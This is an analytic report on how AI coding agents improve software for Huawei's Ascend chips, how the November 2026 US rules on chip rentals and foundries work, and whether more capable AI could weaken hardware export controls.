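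In *Beyond Scaling* (August 2026), Chen, Hou and colleagues used CANN Bench to compare three agents on the Ascend 910C. Their own agent, KOPE, records every change it tries, the result, and the earlier attempt it started from. Before each new attempt, it retrieves the records that seem most useful, including some from other kernels. The other two are CANNBot, Huawei's agent, and CUDA-Agent, a strong system for Nvidia chips with a reported success rate of 98.8 per cent on KernelBench.

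| Agent | Test cases passed with GLM-5.2 | Test cases passed with DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| KOPE | 84.6% | 73.9% |
| CANNBot | 57.8% | 39.3% |
| CUDA-Agent | 14.7% | 9.1% |

CUDA-Agent did not pass all 20 cases for any operation on Ascend. But the contrast with its 98.8 per cent on Nvidia's chips exaggerates the difficulty of Ascend, because its developers had used reinforcement learning to train it on 6,000 CUDA practice tasks, while Chen and colleagues ran its method with general-purpose models.

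KOPE passed only 55.2 per cent of the cases when it used the same model without the linked records of earlier attempts. By trying code on the chip, an agent can therefore learn much of what it couldn't get from public code, and a company with Ascend chips can build up a record of such attempts without anyone's permission.

However, KOPE's kernels ran on average at 0.066 times the speed of Huawei's library, or about one-fifteenth. The simplest kernels ran at 0.66 times the library's speed and the hardest at 0.018 times. A company would have no reason to use most of these kernels unless the library lacked the operation.

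KOPE's experience on one chip also did more to make its code correct on another than to make it fast. Chen and colleagues moved the agent to the SpacemiT K3, a RISC-V processor. With its records from Ascend, it passed 83.3 per cent of the tests, compared with 60.3 per cent without them. But on the cases it could solve with or without those records, using them cut its kernels' speed from 0.39 to 0.15 times that of PyTorch. With records from the K3 as well, it passed 92.2 per cent of the tests and reached 0.79 times PyTorch's speed. Chinese chip makers could therefore share some of what their agents learn, but each would have to learn separately how to make its own chip fast.

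Huawei's newer system, CAKE, did much better in October. On the Ascend 950PR, it passed all the public cases and 98.28 per cent of the secret ones, and its kernels were on average 1.334 times as fast as the existing ones. Pan and colleagues took the best result for each operation from several sets of submissions, so one run would probably do worse. The chip and selection method also differ from those in the KOPE study, so the change from 0.066 to 1.334 doesn't measure two months' progress.

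CAKE averaged 79.31 on the public cases. It passed them all, so its average speed score must have been about 0.59. A kernel with that score has closed roughly 30 per cent of the gap between the existing kernel and the hardware limit, so CAKE left a lot of room for improvement even where it beat Huawei's library.

Agents are most valuable for operations that are too new to have a library kernel. One task in CANN Bench comes from Engram, a recent design by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and the benchmark has no optimised kernel for it. CAKE wrote one and improved it over 20 rounds, using 1,037 calls to a language model. The time for all test cases fell from 1,452 to 776 microseconds. The kernel was 29.5 times faster than running the same calculation as about a hundred small PyTorch steps. However, it took 12.6 times the theoretical minimum time on average.

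The kernel's first official submission failed 12 of the 20 cases. Huawei graded it on a different Ascend chip from the one CAKE had used, and on that chip the kernel's two parts used different memory layouts. CAKE fixed the mistake in the last round. People still review the lessons that CAKE proposes adding to its permanent instructions and decide which changes to accept.

### Learning from PyTorch's compiler

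Good kernels don't guarantee that a whole training program runs well. PyTorch normally performs a model's operations one by one, writing each result to memory before the next begins. On Nvidia's chips, PyTorch's compiler can merge many of these operations and remove unnecessary copying. *TrainBridge* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this compiler cut the training time of a small language model on eight H100s from 338 to 128 seconds. An ordinary port of the same program took 563 seconds on eight Ascend 910Cs, where the available compiler couldn't produce a working version.

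TrainBridge brings some of the benefits of PyTorch's compiler to Huawei's Ascend chips. An agent compares the Nvidia program before and after compilation to work out what the compiler improved. It then checks whether the Ascend program has the same inefficiency and, if so, writes a fix that suits the chip. For example, one step in the language model shifts some of the data by one position, which the original code did through a series of overlapping copies. The compiler removed these copies from the Nvidia version. The agent found another way to get the same result on Ascend, and the step's time fell from 2.60 to 0.51 milliseconds. After working through the compiler's improvements, the agent measures the Ascend program to find the remaining slow parts.

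In three 12-hour trials, a coding agent without the hints reduced the training time from 563 to 419 seconds on average, while TrainBridge reduced it to 283. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-SOL. Every accepted program had to match the original's quality after the same number of training steps, so the agent couldn't gain speed by training a worse model.

Across 27 versions of the language-model program, TrainBridge cut training time on the Ascend chips from 4.0 to 2.0 times that on the H100s. On four other programs, which trained language, image and vision-language models, the ratio fell from 2.8 to 1.5. Agents did most of this work after an initial port with a tool called Kerminal, and tuning took at most 18 hours per program. All the tests used eight chips or fewer in a single server.

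Hardware accounts for some of the remaining difference. The 910C's peak speed is about 76 per cent of the H100's, so it would need about 1.3 times as long even if both chips were equally well used. That makes it possible to estimate the Ascend chip's utilisation relative to the H100's:

relative utilisation = 1 / (0.76 × training time relative to the H100)

The formula gives 47 per cent at 2.8 times the H100's training time and 88 per cent at 1.5 times. It ignores differences in memory and in the links between chips, so the results are approximate. They suggest that the agent removed most of the software penalty on the four programs but only about half on the 27 language-model programs, whose Nvidia versions enthusiasts had spent a long time perfecting.

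### Training a DeepSeek model on Ascend

The best direct measurement of utilisation comes from a far larger job. A team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute took DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and trained it further on scheduling and logistics problems using Huawei's CloudMatrix384, a system of 384 linked Ascend 910Cs. With the publicly available setup, the model's calculations used 11.67 per cent of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. The team raised this to 34.22 per cent, so each chip did 2.93 times as much useful work (*SLAI T-Rex*, 2026).

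The researchers first measured how long the program's different operations took. Communication between chips took 52 per cent of the time the chips spent running kernels. Matrix multiplications were efficient, keeping the cube units busy over 90 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's sparse attention, which saves work by processing only selected parts of a long text, ran inefficiently. One of its kernels used 9.5 per cent of the vector units' capacity, because the chip spent most of the time finding and moving scattered pieces of data. The program also launched more than 200,000 kernels per training step, many of which did little more than copy or convert numbers.

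Much of the solution was conventional engineering. The team split the attention layers between two chips instead of four, which reduced communication. During a pause before one data exchange, the chips ran calculations that didn't depend on its result. Each chip has only 64 gigabytes of memory, so the team moved the optimiser's state (the running figures that training uses to adjust the model) to the servers' ordinary memory. Each chip fetched the next piece while still updating the previous one. The team saved more time by combining small kernels into larger ones.

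An agent called AuraKernel worked on the hardest kernels. A mathematical solver first calculates promising tile sizes. The agent then edits the kernel, tests it on the chip and analyzes the timing. If an approach fails, the agent can return to an earlier version. It saves each successful technique for later use.

AuraKernel can't have been responsible for most of the improvement. Its main targets, the sparse-attention kernels, took about a quarter of the computing time, and computing was about half of the total. Even if the agent had reduced the kernels' time to zero, it would have saved only about an eighth of the total, whereas the whole project saved about two-thirds. But agents may also have helped with some of the team's other changes, since engineers now commonly use them for ordinary programming.

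| Training on the Ascend 910C | Utilisation before | Utilisation after | Source of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.67% of peak | 34.22% of peak | Mostly engineers, with an agent for difficult kernels |
| 27 versions of a small language-model program | About 33% of the H100's utilisation | About 66% | Mostly an agent |
| Four other small programs | About 47% of the H100's utilisation | About 88% | Mostly an agent |

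The first row measures something different from the other two. A chip that matches the H100's utilisation may still run far below its own peak, because the H100 doesn't reach its peak either. But all three rows show that ordinary ports leave a large part of an Ascend chip's capacity unused, and that better software can recover much of it without adding chips.

The DeepSeek result also comes from one model on one system. *SLAI T-Rex* compares the final speed with a public setup that nobody had tuned for this job. A company with experienced Ascend engineers would see a smaller improvement because it would already have made some of the same changes.

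### Serving DeepSeek models to users

Running a finished model is usually easier than training one, but *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) reports that it was still difficult. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, ran two services on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. One used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to grade the answers of 20 other models, and the other used a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash that can also interpret images.

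Both services gave correct results only after 12 changes to the source code of the Ascend version of vLLM. Many of the faults appeared when Yu combined features that worked separately, as has also happened on AMD's chips. The most dangerous fault gave no error message. When the software split the model between two groups of chips, it merged several data streams that should have stayed separate, and the model's answers got worse. Yu also had to turn off several features that would have made the services faster.

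The chips sometimes crashed under heavy load, with error codes that didn't identify the cause. Yu set up a program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. The grading service worked best with about four streams of requests at once. With six, each stream slowed to about a fifth of its earlier speed, and the server completed less work in total. Yu blames kernels and scheduling software that are worse than Nvidia's at handling many requests together.

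Yu concludes that engineers' time, rather than the hardware, is the main cost of such a move, and doesn't mention coding agents. Agents could probably have made many of the 12 changes, since some fixed simple mistakes, such as looking up a value on a chip that didn't have it. They would have had more trouble with the crashes, which happened inside Huawei's compiled kernels and only under certain loads.

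The study covers only one server and one version of the software, and later versions may have fixed many of the faults. Both models use the newest and least-tested features, so a simpler model would have caused fewer problems. But these are the models Chinese companies most want to run, and DeepSeek's next design will probably need new kernels too.

Agents have done best on Ascend when the task was small and had a clear test, such as a single kernel or a training program on one server. Engineers made most of the decisions about how to spread a model over hundreds of chips and keep it running. An agent can try dozens of kernels in an afternoon, but an experiment on a 384-chip system is expensive, and a fault may appear only after hours of use. Agents are getting better at long tasks, so this division of work may not last, but a company that wanted to move its largest models to Ascend in 2026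 still needed a skilled team.

### Whether Chinese companies can use these agents

TrainBridge depends on two American products. Most of the researchers work in Shenzhen, but the main tests used an OpenAI model, and OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China. The method also needs the original program to run on an Nvidia chip so that the agent can study what the compiler did. An older chip might be enough, since the agent needs only the compiler's decisions and not a fast chip. Chen and colleagues suggest storing these decisions in a database for reuse, which would further reduce the need for Nvidia chips.

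The Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were good enough for KOPE to pass most of its tests on individual kernels, 84.6 per cent with one and 73.9 per cent with the other. KernelGenBench found much larger differences between Claude and Chinese models from a few months earlier. A ban on American models would therefore make Chinese porting agents worse for a time but wouldn't stop them.

Most of the evidence on Ascend comes from people with a reason to want good results. Huawei employees wrote the CANN Bench and CAKE papers and helped write the KOPE paper. Their kernel tests are detailed enough for others to repeat, and KOPE's poor speeds suggest that the researchers weren't hiding bad news. But no independent group has measured how much of its Ascend chips' capacity a large Chinese AI company uses in daily work, which would be better evidence of the strength of export controls than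 any kernel benchmark. The published results support the narrower conclusion that agents and engineers together can roughly double or triple the useful work from an Ascend chip whose software was poor to begin with.

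## The November 2026 US rule on foundries and data centres

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits how many chips Chinese companies can use by making it harder for them to rent American AI chips abroad and for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made by TSMC or Samsung. Both restrictions apply regardless of who has the best design tools or kernels. Better software gets more work out of China's AI chips but doesn't increase their number, and AI agents can't replace the factories, machines and memory that a new chip needs.

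The changes BIS set out in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) include a new licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that BIS never enforced.

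### Renting chips abroad

Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule therefore controls the chips instead of the service. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

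"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H100s without reaching the limit. For newer chips the maximum is much lower, at 85 Nvidia Rubins or 75 AMD MI455Xs.

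Training DeepSeek's V3 model on 757 H100s would take about five months. The company reported in December 2024 that training V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same TPP but slower links between chips. The leading laboratories now use far more computing power than this, so the limit rules out training a competitive new model at one site. It still allows research, adapting existing models and serving small ones.

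Better kernels would shorten those five months, but porting the software to AMD's or Google's chips wouldn't get around the limit.

A company could also rent chips at several sites. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which share resources and balance work as a single system. Ten unlinked sites with 757 H100s each could serve many users without a licence. To train one large model across all ten, the company would have to connect them, and BIS would then probably count them as one.

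The rule also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips. Data centres already over the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social networks show their users. The exemption may be a weak point, because the same chips can run recommender systems and language models, and an outsider can't easily tell which they are running.

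### Taking an AI-designed accelerator to a foundry

Suppose a startup's agents have designed an AI accelerator with 100 billion transistors, and it wants TSMC to make the chip. TSMC first has to establish whether the chip falls under US export controls. The procedure comes from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Foundries must presume that a processor made at 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip for data centres. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* lists three ways to overcome the presumption:

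- A designer that BIS has approved, or that meets its criteria for an "authorised" designer, attests that the chip is below the performance threshold.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and verifies the number of transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved verifies the number of transistors.

The usual limit for the second and third routes is 30 billion transistors, according to the Korean trade newspaper ETNews (2026). The startup's accelerator has more than three times as many and is too fast for the first route, so it is a restricted chip whoever designed it. An American startup can still have it made in Taiwan and sell it to American customers, as Nvidia does with its own chips. If the startup is Chinese, TSMC needs a US licence. This was already true before November. BIS guidance from May 2026 confirmed that the licence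 requirement covers any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China.

The November rule matters more for smaller chips, and for chips whose designers lie about them. BIS had found that foundries often couldn't check what a customer told them. A contract might forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and a chip's performance is hard to work out even from the file. So in 2025 BIS chose two facts that are easier to verify, the process, which the foundry already knows, and the transistor count, which it can confirm with the company that packages the chip.

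A designer can still manipulate the transistor count by dividing the 100-billion-transistor accelerator into four pieces of 25 billion, having each made as a separate product, and getting another company to package them together later. This requires redesigning the connections between the pieces, which takes skilled engineers a long time. The 2025 version of the control therefore depended partly on design being difficult, and agents could make this redesign much less work.

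The 2026 version depends much less on it. BIS has closed the second and third routes to any designer that is located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, China, Russia, another country of concern or one of the five countries with the new licence requirement. ETNews describes the change as a way to stop Chinese companies from setting up shell companies in South-East Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

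| Designer of a chip at 16 nm or below | Ways to show it isn't a restricted AI chip before 19 November | Ways since then |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorised | The designer's own attestation | The same |
| Unapproved, in a country without the new limits | A transistor count by the foundry or an approved packager | The same |
| Unapproved, in Singapore or one of the other four countries | A transistor count | None, unless BIS approves the designer |
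| Unapproved, with a Chinese parent | A transistor count | None, unless BIS approves the designer |

The approved designers include Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek, but no mainland Chinese company, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report. TSMC has told its staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has a US licence. Chinese designers can generally still use the older 28 and 40 nanometre processes if their chips don't need high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

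One of Reuters's sources said that some Chinese AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7 nanometre process until 19 November. If that is right, the rule took manufacturing capacity away from them. The designers' AI agents could redo a layout for 28 nanometres, but far fewer transistors would fit on the chip, and each would use more power. Better agents would not get the 7 nanometre version made, because TSMC's decision on whether to make it now depends on who owns the customer.

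### Objections and doubts about enforcement

The most practical objection is that the rule affects many chips unrelated to AI. The 16 and 14 nanometre processes are about a decade old, and Morales (2026) reports in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that the rule threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars. A Chinese designer of television chips could once prove that a chip was harmless by having someone count its transistors, but now needs a licence or a place on BIS's list. Foundries and packagers in allied countries may lose business too. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, and ETNews reports concern about the effect on them.

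China's commerce ministry said the restrictions on remote access interfere with normal trade and disrupt supply chains, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Some people in the American chip industry argue that tighter controls speed up China's efforts to do without American technology, much as critics said of the 2025 ban on design software. The argument has some force here, because orders that TSMC refuses may go to Chinese foundries and help pay for their expansion, though those foundries also need equipment that they can't buy even with more money.

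BIS also claims that some earlier arrangements for renting chips to Chinese companies were already illegal. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable", and a data centre might have thought the arrangements were legal given the 2009 opinion. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still change it.

Enforcement is probably the bigger weakness, because both parts of the rule rely on companies finding out who their customers really are. In an August 2026 letter, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote that Huawei had obtained millions of chips for its Ascend accelerators from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through a front company, Sophgo. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. Moolenaar also warned that some foundries might believe the 2025 checks no longer applied to unapproved designers outside China, because BIS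 had announced that it wouldn't enforce the related AI Diffusion Rule. The November rule amends those checks directly, which makes them harder for foundries to ignore.

Data centres pose the same difficulty. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Rhodium Group writes that the Commerce Department delayed restricting Megaspeed for months before adding it to the Entity List on 23 November. Delays of this kind leave even a clear rule with little effect.

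TSMC has begun looking at customers' parent companies, main shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in the United States, Europe and Japan. If agents make chip design cheap enough for thousands of companies to do it, a foundry that knows a few hundred designers well would have trouble investigating them all, and a front company would be harder to spot.

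### What a Chinese foundry lacks

A Chinese designer that TSMC turns away can go to a Chinese foundry such as SMIC, the country's largest. The quality and number of chips it gets then depend on the foundry's equipment and experience. The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang told Tao that the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck.

A lithography machine prints circuit patterns with light. The finest pattern it can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of the light, λ, and on the numerical aperture of the lens, NA, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects:

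smallest line width = *k* × λ / NA

Software can reduce *k* by calculating distorted mask patterns that print as the intended shapes. But for dense, evenly spaced lines, *k* can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best machines available to Chinese foundries use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the standard model has an aperture of 0.33.

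older machines: 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

EUV machines: 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 10 nanometres

Even with perfect software, therefore, the older machine prints lines three and a half times as wide. SMIC works around this limit, and makes 7 nanometre chips without EUV, by printing a fine layer in several exposures, each slightly offset from the last. This takes more machine time, and every extra exposure adds another chance of error.

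Errors reduce the yield, the share of chips that work. If defects fall randomly on the wafer, then a simple estimate is:

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit area)

An accelerator of 6 square centimetres would have a yield of e^(−0.6), or 55 per cent, with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, and e^(−1.8), or 17 per cent, with 0.3. Actual yields are higher because designers include spare circuits and can switch off faulty ones, but a factory's defects always reduce the yield of large chips most.

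The formula can also be used to compare better design with better manufacturing. OpenAI's work on its own chip suggested that AI could make a whole accelerator about 4 per cent smaller. In the factory with 0.3 defects, that would give about 12 per cent more working chips per wafer, since more would fit and each would be less likely to contain a defect. Reducing the defects to 0.1 while keeping the chip at its original size would give 3.3 times as many working chips.

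High-bandwidth memory is also in short supply, separately from processors. Three companies make nearly all of it, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The memory is made of stacked chips, and connecting them with thousands of vertical wires takes specialised factories and know-how. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. Software can reduce the memory a model needs by compressing its data, but a Chinese company with plenty of processors still can't build a competitive accelerator without high-bandwidth memory.

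Much of the knowledge needed to run a foundry isn't written down. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps, and engineers learn over years which small changes in a machine's behaviour lead to faulty wafers. In 2023, TSMC had to send experienced technicians from Taiwan to help install equipment at its new factory in Arizona, even though it owned all the designs, software and manuals. China's attempt to build an EUV machine also relied on experienced people. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen. It produced EUV light but hadn't made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

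### AI in the factory

AI can speed up some factory work, most clearly the parts that are already calculations. In October 2025, Samsung and Nvidia announced a plan to use more than 50,000 Nvidia chips in Samsung's chip manufacturing. Samsung said its mask-pattern calculations ran 20 times faster after it moved them to Nvidia's hardware. The gain came largely from faster chips and software written for them, and the figure comes from two companies with a commercial interest in it.

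Much faster mask calculations may make little difference to the whole process. Suppose a new chip needs ten days of mask calculations and then 90 days in the factory. Making the calculations 20 times faster would deliver the first chips in 90.5 days instead of 100, and the factory would still produce the same number of wafers each month.

The equipment maker Lam Research tested whether algorithms could replace the judgement of process engineers (Kanarik and colleagues, 2023, *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*). Engineers and algorithms competed to find the right settings for etching a hole in a simulated wafer. Each trial cost a set amount, and whoever reached the target at the lowest total cost won. Algorithms that started from nothing usually did worse than the best engineer. When the engineer did the early exploration and an algorithm did the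 fine tuning, the total cost fell by about half.

The algorithms in that experiment were much simpler than today's agents, which can read manuals and reason about physics, so an agent might now do well at the early exploration too. But the experiment used a simulation, where a trial takes moments. In a real factory, the agent would have to wait for wafers and compete with production for machine time. It would also need the factory's private measurements, because few are public.

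SMIC has such measurements for its own processes and could give them to a Chinese model. If agents helped it find the causes of defects sooner, the higher yield could add more chips than any design tool. This is the most plausible way for AI to weaken the physical controls, though announcements like Samsung's are poor evidence of how much progress has been made. The same technology will also help the companies that China is trying to catch. ASML evidently expects AI to be useful, since it invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral in September 2025, partly to use Mistral's models in its products.

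### The size of the hardware gap

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure, implying about 300,000 for 2025. In peak speed, 600,000 910Cs would equal about 460,000 H100s. Both estimates are more than a year old, and Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked.

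Tao reports that SMIC's total capacity rose by about 10 per cent in a year, to the equivalent of 1.12 million eight-inch wafers a month in September 2026. Most of that capacity is for older processes, so the total is a poor guide to how many AI chips SMIC can make.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The obstacle is chips, since Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia and its best chips do less work for the same power. China has plenty of electricity. The comparison shows how far Chinese companies are from being able to build the largest clusters with their own chips, though one pair of sites can't establish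 the gap between the two countries.

Rhodium Group estimated the national gap in December 2026. It divided the computing power installed in the United States by all the computing power available to Chinese firms, and projected the ratio under two American policies.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows quickly | Gap in 2030 if it grows slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
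| Deals with China | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

In the first scenario, Chinese companies can rent American chips only through the big American cloud companies. In the second, the United States enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws export licences for Nvidia's H200. That chip has the same TPP as the H100, and a rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allows BIS to consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the 2027 gap, from 6 times to 12 times.

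Both scenarios require the United States to stop smuggling and unregulated rentals, which it hasn't managed so far. Under strict enforcement, the 2030 result depends mostly on how fast Chinese factories increase production. The gap would be 17 times with slow growth and 5 times with fast growth.

Better software could have an effect of similar size, but only on generous assumptions. Agents and engineers have roughly doubled or tripled the useful work done by Ascend chips that had poor software. If they tripled it for every chip in China while chips in the United States gained nothing, a 17-fold gap would shrink to about sixfold. The real reduction would be much smaller, because many Chinese companies have already tuned their software, some of their chips are Nvidia's, and American companies use the same kinds of agents.

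Chinese companies can tolerate a large gap for some purposes. Analysts told Tao that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already handle much of the work of running finished models, and that China could compete on cheap, widely available AI. Xiang still expected the difference between the best Chinese and American models to "persist for quite some time", partly because large training clusters are expensive.

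## Whether more capable AI weakens the controls on AI

If better AI makes restricted software easier to replace, a restricted company can get more work out of its chips, train a better model on them, and use that model to improve its software again. Controls on AI would then weaken as AI improved. There is good evidence for the first step of this loop, but the loop probably fades quickly, because software can at most bring chips to their peak speed and the companies with the most chips have the same AI agents. AI is more likely to defeat controls that consist of code, such as safeguards in a chip's driver, than to close a large gap in hardware.

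### Evidence for each link

The evidence is strongest for the first link, that better models make tools easier to replace. On a Chinese chip from Iluvatar CoreX, for example, Claude Code wrote correct kernels for 23 per cent of tasks with a small model and 83 per cent with a strong one.

There is less evidence that replacing tools gives a restricted developer more usable compute. Agents and engineers have doubled or tripled the work that some badly programmed Ascend chips do, but no large Chinese company has published how well its chips run from day to day. The link is mostly theoretical for design tools, because no restricted company is known to have manufactured an AI accelerator with tools that agents wrote.

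The last step in the argument is that more usable compute leads to better models. *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, argues that most gains in AI capability have historically come from using more compute. Yet it puts the best Chinese models "several months" or more behind American ones, even though Chinese companies have far fewer chips. Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed this close through talent, smuggled and rented chips, and copying from American models. Brookings adds that Chinese laboratories have turned to more efficient algorithms and engineering to make up for limited compute. Compute matters, but with so many other factors involved, it would be hard to trace a better Chinese model to better kernels.

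Google, which is not a restricted company, has run the whole loop internally. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program. A second program tests and scores each version, and the best versions go into the next prompt as examples to build on.

AlphaEvolve found a better way to cut matrices into tiles for a kernel used in training Gemini. The kernel became 23 per cent faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1 per cent. Those two figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5 per cent of the training time:

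share of training time × (1 − 1/1.23) = 1%

The system also sped up an attention kernel by up to 32.5 per cent, and its new rule for assigning jobs to servers recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU, though Google's researchers noted that the ordinary synthesis tools had found the same improvement.

Later gains in hardware have been larger, such as OpenAI's 10 to 13 per cent cut in the gate area of its chip's arithmetic units. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, covers all of AI research, of which kernels and circuits are only a small part.

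### How far utilisation can close the gap

Usable compute is the number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation. Suppose an American developer has seven times as much peak computing power as a Chinese one, which is close to some estimates of the national gap, and both use 25 per cent of it. If agents raise the Chinese developer's utilisation to 40 per cent:

increase in usable compute = 40 ÷ 25 = 1.6 times

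remaining gap = 7 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 4.4 times

Perfect utilisation would multiply the Chinese developer's usable compute by four and leave a gap of 1.75. No developer gets close to that in training, because chips sit idle part of the time, waiting for data or for other chips. Both results also assume that the American developer's usable compute stays the same.

| Chinese developer's utilisation | Gap if the American developer stays at 25% | Gap if the American developer reaches 40% |
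|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 times | 11.2 times |
| 40% | 4.4 times | 7 times |
| 100% | 1.75 times | 2.8 times |

The right-hand column is probably more realistic, because programmers have spent longer tuning software for Nvidia's chips than for Huawei's. In that column, a Chinese developer with poor software starts 11.2 times behind. A successful port cuts the gap to seven times by removing the extra penalty from bad software, but the whole hardware gap remains.

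A 1.6-fold gain is equivalent to about four months of growth in the compute used to train leading models. Epoch AI estimated that this compute grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024, and the four-month figure uses the lower rate. The gain would help a developer who is several months behind, but a developer can go from 25 to 40 per cent only once.

### When the loop grows and when it dies out

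The loop keeps going only if each improvement leads to another of at least the same size. Suppose a 1 per cent increase in usable compute makes a model good enough to find a further *r* per cent. A first gain of 10 per cent then leads to gains of 10*r* per cent, 10*r*² per cent and so on. If *r* is less than 1, they add up to roughly:

total gain = 10% ÷ (1 − *r*)

An initial gain of 10 per cent eventually grows to a total of 20 per cent if *r* is 0.5, and 100 per cent if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains never shrink, and the loop continues until something else limits it.

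For kernels, *r* is probably far below 1. AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent, and a model trained with 1 per cent more compute would barely be better at writing kernels. The gains are much larger at first on badly programmed chips, but *r* falls as the code improves because less waste remains to remove. Each round also takes months if it requires training a new model, and the leading developers keep improving during that time.

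AI research has no such fixed limit. If a new training method produces an equally good model with half the compute, another method might halve the compute again. Models that invented such methods could keep improving their successors long after the kernels had reached the hardware's limits. Rhodium Group treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum from today's AI-assisted coding to models that build their successors without human help, which isn't possible yet but may be getting close.

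A restricted developer could use AI for research too, but Anthropic expects the benefits to go mainly to whoever has more chips. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments take compute, so a "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". Suppose better methods triple the American developer's effective compute in a year and double the Chinese developer's. A sevenfold gap in effective compute would grow to 10.5-fold. In that case, more capable AI would strengthen hardware controls.

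The weak step in Anthropic's argument is its assumption that the leader keeps its methods secret. If a Chinese laboratory can copy a method from a published paper or work it out from a finished model, it gets the benefit without running the experiments. The gap would then stay near seven, though it still wouldn't close.

### What cheaper chip design could add

Porting changes only utilisation, but cheaper chip design could also affect the number of chips and their peak speed. A country with few wafers needs to get more useful work from each one. If designing a chip cost much less, a company could afford to design one without the circuits its models don't use. It could also adapt the chip to a weak factory by adding spare circuits where defects are common, or by reducing the need for scarce high-bandwidth memory.

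These gains multiply. Suppose a specialised chip does 1.5 times as much work for the same silicon, AI-improved layouts yield 12 per cent more working chips per wafer, and utilisation rises from 25 to 40 per cent:

1.5 × 1.12 × 1.6 ≈ 2.7

A sevenfold gap would shrink to about 2.6-fold, again if the other side did not improve. The 1.5 is only an assumption, and a chip specialised for today's models might run the next ones badly. American developers can also order specialised chips, and from better factories, as OpenAI did with Jalapeño. Cheaper design would help a restricted developer catch up only if it gained more from specialising than American developers did.

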